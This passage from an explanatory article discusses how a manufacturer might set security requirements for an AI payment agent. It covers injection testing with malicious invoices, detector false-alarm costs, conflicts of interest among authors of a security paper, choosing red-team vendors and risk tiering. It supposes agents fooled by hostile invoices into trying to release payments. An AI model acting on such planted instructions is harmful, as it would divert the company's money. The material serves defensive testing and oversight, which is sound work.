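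Even passing the test honestly leaves the approval step untested. *AI Security Priorities* warns that people who approve many requests from agents will start approving them without checking, and recommends interfaces that let reviewers compare an agent's summary with the original data. The manufacturer's approval screen could show the account number from the supplier record next to the one on the invoice. Replacing the clerk with another AI agent would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because two agents trained on similar data may be fooled by the same invoice.

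### What *AI Security Priorities* asks of standards

The same paper, from July 2026, argues that standards should specify properties an assessor can measure. A monitoring standard should state how quickly a system detects an attack, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much it covers. The paper also recommends guidance on which requirements apply in which settings, regular revision, and instructions for threats the current text does not cover.

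Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alerts false. Suppose the manufacturer receives 10,000 honest invoices a month and five malicious ones, and a detector catches four of the five. If it also flags 1% of the honest ones, staff get 104 alerts, of which 100 are false. At 15 minutes each, the alerts take 26 hours to check. If it flags only 0.1%, staff get 14 alerts, which take three and a half hours. A standard that set only a detection rate would let a vendor pass with a detector that staff soon learn to ignore. Delay also matters, because an alert before the afternoon payment run can stop a theft, while the same alert the next morning only starts an investigation.

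Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI developers and governments. Two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. According to the paper's disclosure statement, several of the recommendations match Irregular's services and could expand the market for them. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents. The statement doesn't cover the author from Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security products.

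RAND, the research institute that co-wrote the paper, gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and had them check whether the method or recommendations favoured the authors' companies. This is better than most industry guidance offers. Irregular's own announcement, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, promotes the findings without repeating the disclosure.

Irregular also helped design the method. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts estimated how hard each would be. Half of the workshop participants came from industry, but the paper doesn't state how many represented companies that buy AI. Importance ratings ran from 1 to 5, but the researchers counted a 5 as 100 points and a 4 as 10. If all 14 people rated a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by more than six points. AI security standards averaged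 32.5 points.

Auditing protocols and specifications for elite security testing received two of the three highest cost-effectiveness scores in the appendix. Both are close to Irregular's business, so the ranking alone is a weak reason to require either. The overlap isn't evidence of bias, since security experts might well favour both anyway.

### Who gains from a new requirement

A mandatory test creates a market. If 500 vendors had to buy a $30,000 injection test four times a year, testers would earn $60 million a year. The people who know how to design such a test often work for companies that would sell it. Excluding them would probably make the standard worse, but buyers shouldn't let them write it alone.

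Established vendors can also gain from costly requirements. Four tests a year cost $120,000, which is 2.5% of revenue for a vendor with 40 customers paying $120,000 each, but 25% for a vendor with four such customers. A large vendor may therefore support a costly requirement partly because it hurts smaller rivals more.

A buyer can reduce these problems by writing a requirement that accepts any competent tester, describes the result instead of a product, and lets the vendor propose an equivalent test. If a proposed requirement can be met only with a product sold by whoever wrote it, the buyer should ask for evidence that nothing else works.

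### Choosing the tester

The manufacturer's requirement depends on an outside tester who can write good attacks. *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives criteria for choosing one. It covers consultants and automated tools that carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes warning signs such as stock attack libraries presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that look only at the model's text and ignore its tool calls. A good provider runs attacks over several turns of conversation, produces findings specific to the customer's system, and has a person verify the serious ones. It should also say how long it keeps the customer's data and whether other model providers receive any. These answers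 matter to the manufacturer because the payment agent's tester may see real invoices.

OWASP wants buyers to demand metrics they can understand and reproduce. For chatbots, these include how often attackers get past the safeguards and how serious any data leaks are. For agents, they include the rate of unsafe tool calls. Suppose the payment agent tries to release a payment in response to 20% of malicious invoices and the accounting system blocks every attempt. No money leaves, but the manufacturer learns from the rate that it depends entirely on one setting. OWASP also asks for logs that let the buyer replay an attack step by step, because a model may respond differently the next time.

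The German testing firm usd criticises OWASP's "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0" (2026) for dividing systems too broadly into simple and advanced, since even a basic chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also thinks the criteria emphasise automated tools too much and the surrounding software too little. usd sells tests by human experts, so it gains if buyers agree. Its objection to the two categories is still a good one, and OWASP's separate guide, *AI security testing*, supports its point about the surrounding software by listing conventional security testing alongside attacks on the model.

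### The case against more requirements

Each new requirement costs money, and the expense is hardest on small vendors. Buyers also duplicate one another's tests. If ten customers each insisted on their own test after each of four model changes a year, the vendor would pay $1.2 million a year instead of $120,000 for one shared test per change. The vendor could have spent some of that money on a better approval screen, which might prevent more theft than the tenth test of the same agent.

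One reply is to match the requirements to the risk. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) recommends proportional safeguards that fit with existing standards. The manufacturer could use its risk tiers to decide how much testing each agent needs. An agent that only summarises public price lists might need a yearly test with published attacks, while one that drafts payments would get the full set of tests. An agent that can release money would need even stricter limits. The agent's permissions in the accounting system should determine its tier, not the business team's description of the product. Tiering also gives vendors a reason to remove dangerous permissions, since the agent then needs fewer tests.

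Buyers can avoid duplicate testing through mutual recognition, in which they accept each other's test results. This works only if the results cover the same model, tools and settings, so each buyer still has to read the report. It also makes a lenient tester more attractive to vendors, since one easy pass would satisfy every customer. A buyer could guard against this by also testing with 20 secret invoices of its own, which would cost far less than a full test.

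Expiry dates help when a requirement turns out to target the wrong control. The manufacturer could let the testing clause lapse after two years unless someone can show that it found real weaknesses. But vendors invest less in controls if they expect the demand to disappear, as with the software form that the US government withdrew, so the parts of the requirement should expire at different times. The attack set might last six months and the 5% limit a year, while the ban on releasing payments stays for the whole contract.

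Scheduled revision lets the manufacturer act on what it has learned. If the agent passes every test while attackers keep fooling it in real use, the attack set needs replacing. If neither the tests nor attackers find a weakness, the manufacturer can test less often. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for research on whether organisations that score well in security assessments have fewer incidents. Until such research exists, buyers have to rely on their own records, so the manufacturer should keep every test result and compare it with what happens afterwards.
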